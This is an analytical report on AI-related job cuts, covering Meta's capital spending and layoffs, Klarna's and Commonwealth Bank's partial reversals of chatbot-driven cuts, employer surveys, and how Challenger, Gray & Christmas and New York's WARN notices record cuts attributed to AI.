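A company pays for a data centre well before the full cost appears in its profits. If it buys servers for $6 billion and expects them to last six years, it pays the $6 billion at once but deducts $1 billion from profit each year for six years. Accountants call this yearly charge depreciation.

If the company buys another $6 billion of servers every year, depreciation rises to $2 billion in the second year, $3 billion in the third and $6 billion in the sixth. Its spending on servers stays the same, but its profit falls by another $1 billion each year unless it earns more or cuts something else. Laying off 2,500 people who each cost $400,000 a year saves $1 billion a year, which offsets one year's increase in depreciation, but the company has to find another $1 billion the next year.

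Meta's depreciation and amortisation, a similar charge for assets such as patents, came to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Most of the charges for this year's equipment are still to come.

The effect on cash is much faster. Meta's free cash flow, the cash it gets from running its business minus its capital expenditure, has turned negative. The table combines Meta's results with figures from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Some entries are calculated from the others.

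| Quarter | Cash from the business | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $36.2 billion | $22.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

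Meta's business brought in slightly more cash in the latest quarter than a year earlier, so equipment spending explains the whole fall in free cash flow. The pressure on free cash flow will probably get worse before the end of the year. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months and would have to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three to reach its forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion.

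Profit is also under pressure, though less than the 37% fall in third-quarter operating profit suggests. That fall was mainly due to a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen 11%. But revenue rose 26%, so Meta's operating margin would still have fallen to about 35%, from 40% a year earlier.

Meta deducts some AI spending from profit straight away, as it does most salaries. This includes the cloud services it rents from other companies and the fees it pays to use their AI models. Meta also blamed its higher costs on these two expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026).

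The forecast of up to $169 billion in expenses, which Chapman cites, covers the costs Meta deducts to calculate its 2026 profit, including pay and depreciation. The $135 billion to $145 billion is what Meta pays for equipment, including equipment for its data centres. Adding the two figures would count some of the equipment twice, because its depreciation is already in the expenses. In October, Meta raised the expense forecast to between $175 billion and $179 billion, but the legal settlement accounts for the entire increase since July.

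### How Meta is paying for the equipment

Meta got most of the extra cash by halting share buybacks and borrowing. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. That difference alone more than covered the increase of about $20 billion in capital expenditure between the two periods. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It ended June with $90.3 billion in cash and securities, more than at the start of the year, so it was not short of money when it laid people off.

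But neither borrowing nor stopping buybacks raises operating profit, because buybacks never counted as an expense and borrowing adds interest payments. These measures provided cash for Meta's data centres but did not offset the depreciation that follows. Layoffs do reduce expenses, so they are more useful for protecting profit than for raising cash. Meta also had a target to meet, since it told investors in April and July that it expected a higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025.

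Meta could also save money at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the division lost $8.6 billion in the first half of the year and that Meta will shift investment from it to AI. Reducing that loss by a fifth would save about as much as the 8,000 layoffs.

### How little the job cuts cover

Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion to $115.9 billion in the year to June 2026. The table compares that increase with what Microsoft would save if 3,000 people, the most it expects, accepted its exit offer. It also makes the same comparison for Meta, whose increase is measured from its 2025 spending to the midpoint of its 2026 forecast. The cost per employee, including salary, shares and benefits, is an assumption in both columns.

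| | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 3,000 (assumed) | About 8,000 |
| Yearly cost per employee | $300,000 (assumed) | $400,000 (assumed) |
| Yearly saving | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Rise in capital expenditure | $51.3 billion | About $68 billion |
| Saving as a share of the rise | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Departures needed to cover the whole rise | 171,000 | About 170,000 |

Microsoft would have to lay off about three-quarters of its employees to cover the increase. Meta couldn't cover it through layoffs, because it would need to cut more than twice as many people as it employed at the end of 2025.

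Meta does not report wages in its results, but it does report the cost of the shares it awards to staff. At a yearly rate, this was about $235,000 per employee in the first half of 2025 and about $350,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase probably went to a small number of highly paid AI specialists, who were unlikely to be among those laid off, so the earlier figure is a better guide to what a typical employee received. With salary and benefits added, a total of $400,000 per employee seems reasonable and may be a little low.

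Assuming a higher saving per job doesn't change the conclusion. At $600,000 each, Meta's 8,000 layoffs would save $4.8 billion, or 7% of the increase in spending. If the 6,000 unfilled vacancies also count as savings, the total at $400,000 for each of the 14,000 jobs is $5.6 billion, or 8%. At Microsoft, up to 10,400 departures in 2026 would save about $3.1 billion at $300,000 each, or 6%.

The layoffs increase Meta's free cash flow even less than its profit, because the company counts the shares it gives employees as an expense but doesn't pay cash for them. If half of each person's $400,000 is in shares, the layoffs add about $1.6 billion a year to free cash flow instead of $3.2 billion.

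Severance pay also used up most of the savings in the first year. Meta recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs, or almost $150,000 for each person laid off. If regular pay stopped at the end of July on average, Meta would save about $1.3 billion in salaries by the end of December, only about $150 million more than the severance cost. This may be one reason why Meta did not lower its expense forecast when it announced the layoffs, although its January forecast may already have allowed for them.

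### Savings that recur each year

Meta saves the salaries every year but buys each server only once, so these percentages may understate the savings relative to the spending. Over six years, the 8,000 layoffs would save about $19 billion at the same assumed cost, or 28% of the $68 billion increase. For Microsoft's 3,000 departures, the figure would be about 11%.

This is a good argument if the extra spending lasts only a year. If Meta keeps spending about $140 billion a year, the layoffs cover less than 5% of the additional $68 billion each year. Continued spending looks more likely for now. Gerut cites a forecast that spending on technology infrastructure across the industry will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Servers also wear out or become outdated, so a company has to replace them to keep its computing capacity.

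The savings from the layoffs would pay for only a small part of a data centre, but they matter more for profit, because they recur each year, as depreciation does. Meta's depreciation rose by $4.1 billion in the first half of the year, or about $8.2 billion at a yearly rate. On the assumptions above, the layoffs would offset almost 40% of that increase. In a quarter like the latest one, the full saving would be worth about 1.2 cents per dollar of revenue, which is about a quarter of the fall in Meta's operating margin excluding the legal charge.

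Even so, Meta isn't spending less on its workforce overall. Share-based pay alone cost $4.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, almost three times what the layoffs would save in six months. Chapman mentions Meta's expensive hiring of AI experts, which probably explains part of the increase. Much of the money saved by the layoffs has therefore gone to other employees.

Layoffs may also help persuade investors that management is controlling costs, especially when some doubt that the AI spending will pay off. It is unclear how much this helped Meta. Its shares rose more than 5% after the third-quarter results despite the negative free cash flow, and Gerut attributes the rise to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's AI tools. If investors accept spending on data centres while revenue grows this fast, Meta may have had less need to show that it was controlling costs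 than its managers thought.

Even so, AI was probably the main cause of Meta's layoffs. The company has made deep cuts for other reasons before, and it might have trimmed some teams anyway. But with revenue growing by more than 25%, it would have had little reason to lay off a tenth of its staff if it had not been spending so much on AI and expecting AI to do more of the work.

### The reasons Pinterest and Snap gave

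Pinterest and Snap, which also run social media platforms, described their cuts as a way to move resources. The table compares their statements, as quoted by Chapman, with Gale's memo.

| Company | Share of staff cut | Where the resources would go | AI named in the quoted statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 10% | "Other investments" | No |
| Pinterest | Just under 15% | AI-focused roles and AI-powered products | Yes |
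| Snap | About 16% | "Highest-priority initiatives" | No |

Pinterest, which announced its cuts in January, was the most open about AI. But moving money to AI-focused roles means paying different employees, and may involve little spending on data centres. Pinterest also said it was changing how it sells advertising and other services, which could have led it to cut some sales jobs regardless of AI.

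Snap's explanation is the hardest to connect to AI. Its priorities may well include AI products, but it also wanted to reach a net profit sooner, and money saved for that purpose can't also pay for new projects. The profit goal would have given Snap a reason to cut staff even without plans for AI, whereas Meta was already making billions of dollars in profit every quarter.

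## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia: AI job cuts partly reversed

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) changed course at a later stage than Meta, which stopped planning its second round of layoffs before announcing it. Both had put AI into customer service, then decided they needed more people there than they had expected. Neither gave up on AI. Klarna hired only a small number of customer service staff. CBA kept 45 jobs in 2025 but, by its union's count, cut more than 1,000 roles in 2026.

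### Klarna's claim about 700 agents

Klarna launched an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's models, in early 2024. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. It had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million that year. According to The Decoder, the assistant's tasks included refunds and returns.

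The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. At that figure, each agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or more than 150 per working day, which is possible only if many conversations were short or agents handled several at once. The figure is easy to misread because Klarna also laid off 700 people, a tenth of its staff, in 2022. Klarna's press office told Entrepreneur reporter Shibu that those layoffs were unrelated to the assistant, and the dates support this.

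Klarna also reported that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. This comparison probably overstates the assistant's advantage, because it may have taken mostly easy questions, while the earlier average included disputes that nobody could have settled in two minutes. The 25% fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, because customers who get a useless answer tend to come back.

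### How Klarna's workforce shrank by 40%

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had reduced its headcount by about 40%. He attributed this partly to investment in AI and partly to attrition after a hiring freeze, according to *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), a news item reposted on Sina. By December 2023, Klarna had stopped hiring for roles other than engineering.

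Attrition could account for most of the fall. If a fifth of the staff left each year and Klarna replaced nobody, its workforce would be 36% smaller after two years without any layoffs. But AI could still be the reason Klarna didn't replace the people who left.

Klarna also had other reasons to stop hiring. According to Fortune (2024), it began 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly preparing to go public, so it needed to show investors that it could control costs. Siemiatkowski also liked to make large claims about AI. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he had used an AI version of himself to present the company's results, to prove that the technology could eventually replace all jobs. It is therefore unclear how much of the 40% was due to AI.

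The 700 agents may not be part of the 40%. When Klarna later resumed recruiting people for customer service, it said it was hiring them "directly", which suggests that other agents worked for outside contractors. Replacing a contractor's staff would lower Klarna's costs without changing its own headcount.

### Why Klarna went back to hiring people

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, in the same month that he credited AI with helping to shrink the company. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) reports that Klarna began a trial of remote human agents so that customers could always reach a person. Huxiu compares the agents' work to ride-hailing and says the conditions were worse than in ordinary employment.

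The assistant evidently handled many routine requests well, so the trouble was probably with the rest. A Klarna spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, that the company needed people "for complex, sensitive cases". These could include customers who have been defrauded or can't make a payment. Such customers may account for a small share of chats, but a company that handles people's debts has to treat them well.

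Klarna kept automating after it started recruiting. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The analyst Kate Leggett had criticised Klarna for having "overpivoted" to AI. Both could be right, since a company can successfully automate most of its chats and still have too few people to handle the rest.

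A year later, in November 2026, Klarna's spokesperson told Hong that the company had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people. Even 85 hires would do only a tenth of the work that Klarna says its assistant does. The assistant has therefore mostly kept the work it took over from people, and the new hiring is a correction for the customers it served badly.

### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

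In July 2025, CBA told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quoted a spokesman as saying the bank was "automating simple queries".

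Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's main evidence, that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if correct, this doesn't seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. It is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a day, so someone working 37.5 hours a week would need to spend 50 minutes on each call to fill that time. If an agent can answer 40 calls a day, ten agents could have handled all 2,000. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, in which case most of the planned cuts depended on work the bot had not yet taken over.

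The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer.

CBA could have settled the argument by showing the union its call figures. The union, which says the bank refused, took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

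On 21 August 2025, with the case still open, CBA reversed its decision. It told Human Resources Director that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

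The bank therefore misjudged how much work would reach its staff. The quality of the bot's answers wasn't in dispute. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused banks more broadly of using AI to justify cutting costs, according to The Market Online. The bot did answer calls, so this doesn't look like plain AI washing, but people are likely to suspect it when a bank keeps its call figures private.

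### How fewer calls can leave almost as much work

A hypothetical call centre shows how such a mistake can happen. Of its 1,000 daily calls, 700 are simple, such as balance checks, and take four minutes each. The other 300 are difficult, such as payment disputes, and take 20 minutes each.

If a bot resolves all 700 simple calls, the staff take 70% fewer calls but save only 32% of their time. In practice, the bot may resolve 500 and pass the other 200 to staff. Those 200 take six minutes each, because the callers are annoyed and have to explain their problem again. The last row of the table adds a 20% rise in calls of every kind.

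| Situation | Calls that reach staff | Staff time needed | Change in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 1,000 | 8,800 minutes | – |
| Bot resolves all 700 simple calls | 300 | 6,000 minutes | Down 32% |
| Bot resolves 500 and passes on 200 | 500 | 7,200 minutes | Down 18% |
| The same, with 20% more calls | 600 | 8,640 minutes | Down 2% |

In the last case, the centre still needs almost all of its staff, though a manager who looked only at the number of calls would think that 40% of them could go. The job has also become harder, since the average call now takes more than 14 minutes, up from less than nine, and agents get fewer easy calls between the hard ones. For the same reason, the two-thirds of chats that Klarna's assistant handled may have been less than two-thirds of the work.

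Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, gave a similar explanation in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026). He said chatbots often have to refer customers to someone who can judge how serious a problem is and find a creative solution within the rules.

These cases are poor evidence of what AI can do now, because Klarna's figures date from February 2024, CBA's bot dates from mid-2025, and AI models have improved greatly since. A system built in late 2026 could probably resolve many of the 200 calls that the hypothetical bot passed on, and some of the difficult ones too. But CBA misjudged how many customers would call, and a better bot would still not predict call numbers.

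### What Commonwealth Bank has done since

CBA has cut far more jobs since the reversal than it restored. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank cut about 300 jobs early in 2026, mostly in technology; 176 in technology and engineering in July; and at least 172 more in technology in September. The union puts the year's total at more than 1,000. The bank says over 500 people whose roles it cut have moved to other jobs at the bank, so the number who left may be closer to half the union's figure.

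AI's part in these cuts is harder to identify than in 2025, when the bank named a particular bot. This time it said that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", an explanation that would fit almost any reorganisation. The union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, but iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported the bank's denial that the jobs were going overseas. In AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), Ed Husic, who chairs the Australian parliament's banking committee, also spoke of banks moving work offshore as well as using AI. If the union and Husic are right, workers overseas, rather than AI, are doing some of the work.

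CBA has also changed how it plans for AI. *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026) reports that the bank has divided every role into its tasks and the skills required, so that it can show employees which other jobs they could move into. The bank is spending roughly $90 million over three years on its workforce programme, and more than 34,000 employees use its AI-powered career platform.

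This list of tasks should help the bank see that answering simple queries is only part of a phone agent's job. The list alone would not have prevented the 2025 mistake, because it doesn't show how often customers will need each task.

### Other companies that hired people back

Ford is the best-known example from 2026, though it isn't clearly a reversal of job cuts. The carmaker relied heavily on automated quality checks that didn't work as well as it had hoped. According to several reports, it hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers in June. But the SmarterArticles blog post *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) says this happened over three years, and that many of the 350 were former employees. Some were promoted, so the number who came back must be below 350. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality.

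Syndio, which makes software for setting pay, rehired someone for a different reason. Huxiu reports that it laid off staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. They included Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. Syndio's chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, assumed that the remaining employees would stay because jobs were hard to find, but some of those she most wanted to keep resigned. By August, Syndio had hired Vidales again.

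Rehiring someone doesn't always cancel the saving from a layoff. Huxiu also mentions an employee who returned six weeks after an AI-related layoff on 40% less pay, so an employer that cut the job to save money would still have achieved much of its aim.

### Surveys of employers who regret the cuts

Three surveys from 2026 suggest that reversals are common, but all three sponsors sell services connected with hiring or losing staff.

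| Sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, which sells career transition services | 600 human resources staff involved in layoffs in the past year (February) | 54.6% found that AI-related cuts were not worth it |
| Robert Half, a recruitment firm | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI (published July) | 32% later reinstated the same or similar jobs |
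| SHL, which sells tests of job skills | 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers (June and July) | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |

Careerminds' survey is the most useful one on whether companies regret the cuts, because its respondents were close to the decisions. Huxiu reports that those who thought the cuts weren't worth it said AI needed more human supervision than expected. Only 8.4% of respondents said the changes had fully met expectations and that they would do the same again. More than a third of the companies had refilled over half of the jobs they cut. But respondents gave their opinions, and a company that cut ten jobs counts as much in the results as one that cut 4,000.

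Robert Half's 32% doesn't measure how often AI failed, since some managers may have rehired because their companies were growing. Hong reports that 39% of the managers who reinstated jobs cited higher business demand. It is also unclear how many people the 32% is based on. Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026) describes an April survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers but doesn't include the 32%, which may come from a different survey.

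SHL's result is too high to believe. Among American respondents, it was 19.1%. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so this would mean AI had replaced some 30 million people whose employers then wanted them back. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. That count surely misses some cuts, but not tens of millions. Many respondents must have understood the question more loosely than SHL intended. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) points out that the survey recorded invitations to return, not completed rehires.

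The widely quoted 30% from the research firm Gartner is a forecast, not a survey result. Gartner predicts that employers will need to rehire that share of the employees replaced by AI (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*).

### Why reversals are easier to see than cuts that worked

A reversed job cut makes news when a union announces a victory, a chief executive admits a mistake, or former employees write on LinkedIn that they have their jobs back. When a cut works, the bot keeps answering calls, and journalists don't write about a bank that still doesn't need the people it laid off a year ago.

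Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies may rehire quietly, particularly if shareholders liked the original cuts. CBA's reversal became public because a union was involved, and Klarna's attracted attention because the company had boasted about its assistant. A business with no union and no earlier publicity could refill 45 jobs without outsiders noticing.

Two known cases therefore aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. If only these two companies had changed course, the rate would be 10% if 20 companies had replaced staff with AI and 0.1% if 2,000 had, and newspapers would have carried the same two stories either way. To calculate the rate, researchers would have to list companies when they announce cuts, before anyone knows how the cuts will turn out, and check a year or two later who is doing the work.

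They would also have to decide what counts as a failure. CBA restored all 45 jobs, but Klarna hired a few people while its assistant took on more work.

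## How job cuts blamed on AI are counted and disclosed

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps the most widely quoted list of announced job cuts in the United States. Its figures go back to 1989, and it has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total. The AI count is a useful record of what employers say, but a poor measure of how many people have lost their jobs to AI, because it includes jobs that may not be cut until 2030 and misses cuts where the employer did not disclose AI's role.

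### How the firm decides that AI is the reason

The firm's researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive. They record how many jobs an employer plans to cut and the reason it gives. The publication Human Resources Director points out that the count doesn't independently measure what drove each cut. If a company engages in AI washing, its cuts still count toward the AI total.

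Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) lists 25 reasons for job cuts, including bankruptcy and avian flu. Three concern technology. The figures for 2025 come from the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

| Reason | When the firm uses it | Cuts in 2025 | Cuts in January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | The employer ties the cuts to AI | 54,836 | 112,713 |
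| Technological Update (possibly AI) | New technology is the main reason, and the employer only alludes to AI | 20,219 | 12 |
| Technological Update (automation) | Presumably other kinds of automation | Not listed | 1,353 |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts under AI even when a company only expects AI to replace the work. In July 2026, the payments company Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger attributed the cuts to AI. The firm also seems to count cuts that free up money for AI. Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, said of the April cuts that the money for the lost roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the jobs, according to CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and publishes notes on economic data.

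The other case is Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, which cut 12 nurses' jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. The software's maker advertises AI tools, but the hospital did not make clear which product it was using. The firm therefore listed the 12 jobs under "possibly AI", the only entry in that category in the first seven months of the year. Only Visa's cuts are in the AI total, although Montefiore may be a clearer case of software taking over workers' tasks.

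The count also depends heavily on wording, as the near-disappearance of "possibly AI" shows. In the first half of 2025, employers explicitly blamed AI for 75 job cuts and technology in general for about 20,000. In the second half, they blamed AI for almost 54,800, and the "possibly AI" category hardly grew. AI did not improve nearly enough in the middle of 2025 to explain the increase. A few very large announcements contributed, but employers must also have become more willing to name AI. Andy Challenger has said that companies have swung from hedging to "aggressively citing it".

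Some of the growth since then therefore comes from a change in how cuts are labeled. AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 160% higher than in the same months of 2025. If "possibly AI" cuts are included in both years, the rise is about 90%.

### The AI figures for 2025 and 2026

The newest report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) came out on 3 December and covers November. November's AI figures come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The rest of the table comes from the firm's earlier reports, and the rows for March and August to October are partly calculated from running totals.

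| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
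| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The share of job cuts blamed on AI rose from 5% to 21% partly because other cuts fell. The 2025 total included about 308,000 government jobs, most of them federal, while the 2026 total included fewer than 24,000 by November. If employers had blamed AI for as many cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, its share would still have risen from 4.7% to 7.9%.

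The monthly figures vary widely because a few large companies can dominate them. May's total, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) calls the highest since tracking began, makes up more than a quarter of the AI cuts for the year so far. The three months after July brought 8,688 AI cuts in total, far fewer than the spring figures would have suggested. November's rebound isn't much of a trend either, though different companies were behind it. Andy Challenger said that insurers and consumer product makers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

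### What the count does with Kroger, Barclays and Microsoft

The three companies' October announcements covered 68,000 jobs, but the firm counted only 43,994 cuts by all employers that month, so it cannot have included every job announced. The table shows how the firm most likely treated each plan under its published rules.

| Plan | Month of entry | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroger | October 2026 | 3,000 | Probably restructuring |
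| Barclays | None, unless a figure for American jobs appears | Unknown | Would depend on the bank's wording |
| Microsoft's exit offer | Probably once the number of departures is known | Up to 3,000, if Microsoft's forecast is right | Voluntary buyouts |

Kroger's cuts are the simplest to count. The firm records a multi-year reduction in full when the employer announces it, so all 3,000 jobs count toward October.

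The firm doesn't seem to have counted Kroger's 3,000 job cuts under AI. 中财网 reports that November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most about 1,300, which is too low to include them. Restructuring would be a better fit for Greg Foran's memo, in which he complained about layers and handoffs and mentioned "technology" but not AI. Kroger is therefore on AP's list of cuts tied to AI but apparently not in the best-known count.

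The rule about long plans probably had a much larger effect in November. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 says it will do so through automation. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the most in any month since at least 2012, and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. Most of both figures probably come from this plan. If the plan was counted under AI, a programme that runs for about four years could account for more than half of November's AI total. Inland News Today wrote that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November, although not all of those workers had left.

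CME Group (2025) cautions that employers can drop announced job cuts if circumstances change, and that the announcements can include open positions and withdrawn hiring plans as well as filled jobs.

Barclays' cuts are harder to count because the firm that compiles the count covers announcements by "U.S.-based employers" and lists them by the location of the layoffs or the company's headquarters. Barclays is based in London and hasn't said how many of the 5,000 jobs are in the United States. Any U.S. cuts could reasonably be included, but only after the bank or an official notice disclosed the number.

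The firm does seem to count job cuts among American companies' foreign staff. In July, it recorded 5,315 cuts in Washington state, where Microsoft is based. Microsoft announced about 4,800 layoffs worldwide that month, and the state's total is large enough to include nearly all of them. The American figures may therefore include a developer in India laid off by Microsoft but not one laid off by Barclays.

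The firm also seems to have counted Microsoft's two voluntary offers differently. It lists buyouts as a separate reason for job cuts, with 1,295 in all of 2025 and 9,819 in the first seven months of 2026. Subtracting the 8,750 people eligible for Microsoft's spring programme leaves 1,069, which would be an ordinary number for all other employers combined. So the firm probably counted everyone who received the spring offer, more than three times as many as accepted it. If it had also counted all 60,000 offers in October, that month's total would have been about 104,000, the second highest of the year.

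Challenger, Gray & Christmas may have included Microsoft's 4,800 July layoffs in the 10,970 cuts it recorded under AI that month, even though Amy Coleman said that AI was not replacing the eliminated roles. The firm can't have recorded them all under restructuring, because that category had only 2,815 cuts across all employers. It could have recorded them under market conditions or closures. But technology companies announced 9,867 cuts in July, including Microsoft's, so if Microsoft's were not counted under AI, at most about 5,100 of the AI cuts came from technology companies. More than half would then have come from other industries, which conflicts with Andy Challenger's statement in the same report that AI-related cuts had been limited outside technology. This is an inference from totals, and the firm may have split the layoffs between several reasons.

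### How large is the AI total compared with all layoffs?

The official measure of layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired and how many left. In 2025, American employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month, or about 20 million for the year.

The 54,836 cuts attributed to AI in 2025 would be about 0.3% of that number. If layoffs continued at the same pace in 2026, the 142,393 cuts announced by November would be about 0.8%. The firm's count of 2025 cuts for all reasons was only about 6% of the official figure, because most employers that lay people off never announce it where a national researcher would find it.

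Reuters' *US weekly jobless claims at 57-year lows amid low layoffs* (2026) reports that 189,000 Americans filed new unemployment claims in the last week of October, matching the lowest level since 1969. Even that weekly total was higher than the number of job cuts employers had attributed to AI in eleven months.

These comparisons show that announced AI cuts do not drive American layoffs as a whole, but they are less informative about particular occupations. JOLTS includes waiters dismissed after a few weeks and builders whose project has ended, while AI cuts are concentrated among software developers and other office workers, among whom 142,393 jobs is a much larger proportion.

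JOLTS also can't be used to check the AI total, because it doesn't record why people were dismissed. It counts departures in the month they happen, so most of Kroger's 3,000 job cuts will appear in it between 2027 and 2029 if Kroger uses layoffs. If Kroger relies on attrition, the departures will mostly appear as resignations and retirements. Microsoft's voluntary exits should also fall outside layoffs and discharges.

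### Why private trackers report different totals

Private websites keep their own lists, and one reports more than 170,000 people affected in 2026, close to 30,000 more than Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted. A tracker can reach a higher total by accepting weaker links to AI, including companies outside the United States, or counting people who only received an offer to leave.

Layoffs.fyi also counts cuts at companies that lost business because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas would file those cuts under a reason such as a downturn in demand, unless the companies mentioned AI.

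Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) includes Oracle, a software and cloud company, whose workforce fell by 21,000 in a year while it was spending heavily on data centres. Oracle plausibly shifted money from staff to data centres, but a fall in headcount also reflects resignations and hiring. For example, if 25,000 people left and Oracle hired 4,000, its workforce would shrink by 21,000, but many of those who left might have resigned. A single decision about whether to count such a fall as layoffs could account for most of the difference between two trackers' totals.

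Rhodes's total of over 200,000 technology layoffs counts everyone who received Microsoft's October offer. If 3,000 people accept it, the total is too high by 57,000.

Unlike a monthly total, a list of named companies lets readers look up each entry and remove it if they don't believe the link to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas applies its rules more consistently, but its reports name only a few of the employers behind each figure, so guessing where the firm counted Microsoft's cuts takes a lot of subtraction.

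### New York's question about automation

All these counts rely on what employers choose to say. New York has tried asking employers directly about AI's role, through the notices that large employers must file before mass layoffs.

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The notices state where and when people will lose their jobs, which makes them more concrete than most announcements, but federal law doesn't require employers to explain the cause. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) used the notices to identify more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month, including 2,346 at the ice cream maker Dreyer's.

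New York's version is stricter. It applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice. An employer must file a notice if it lays off at least 250 full-time employees at a site, or at least 25 if they make up a third or more of the staff there. Closures and some other changes also require a notice.

In March 2025, New York's Department of Labor began requiring employers to say on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. Those that answer yes must identify the technology, such as AI or robots. New York was the first state to ask this.

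By early 2026, about 160 employers, including Amazon and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had filed notices with the new question, and none had answered yes. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

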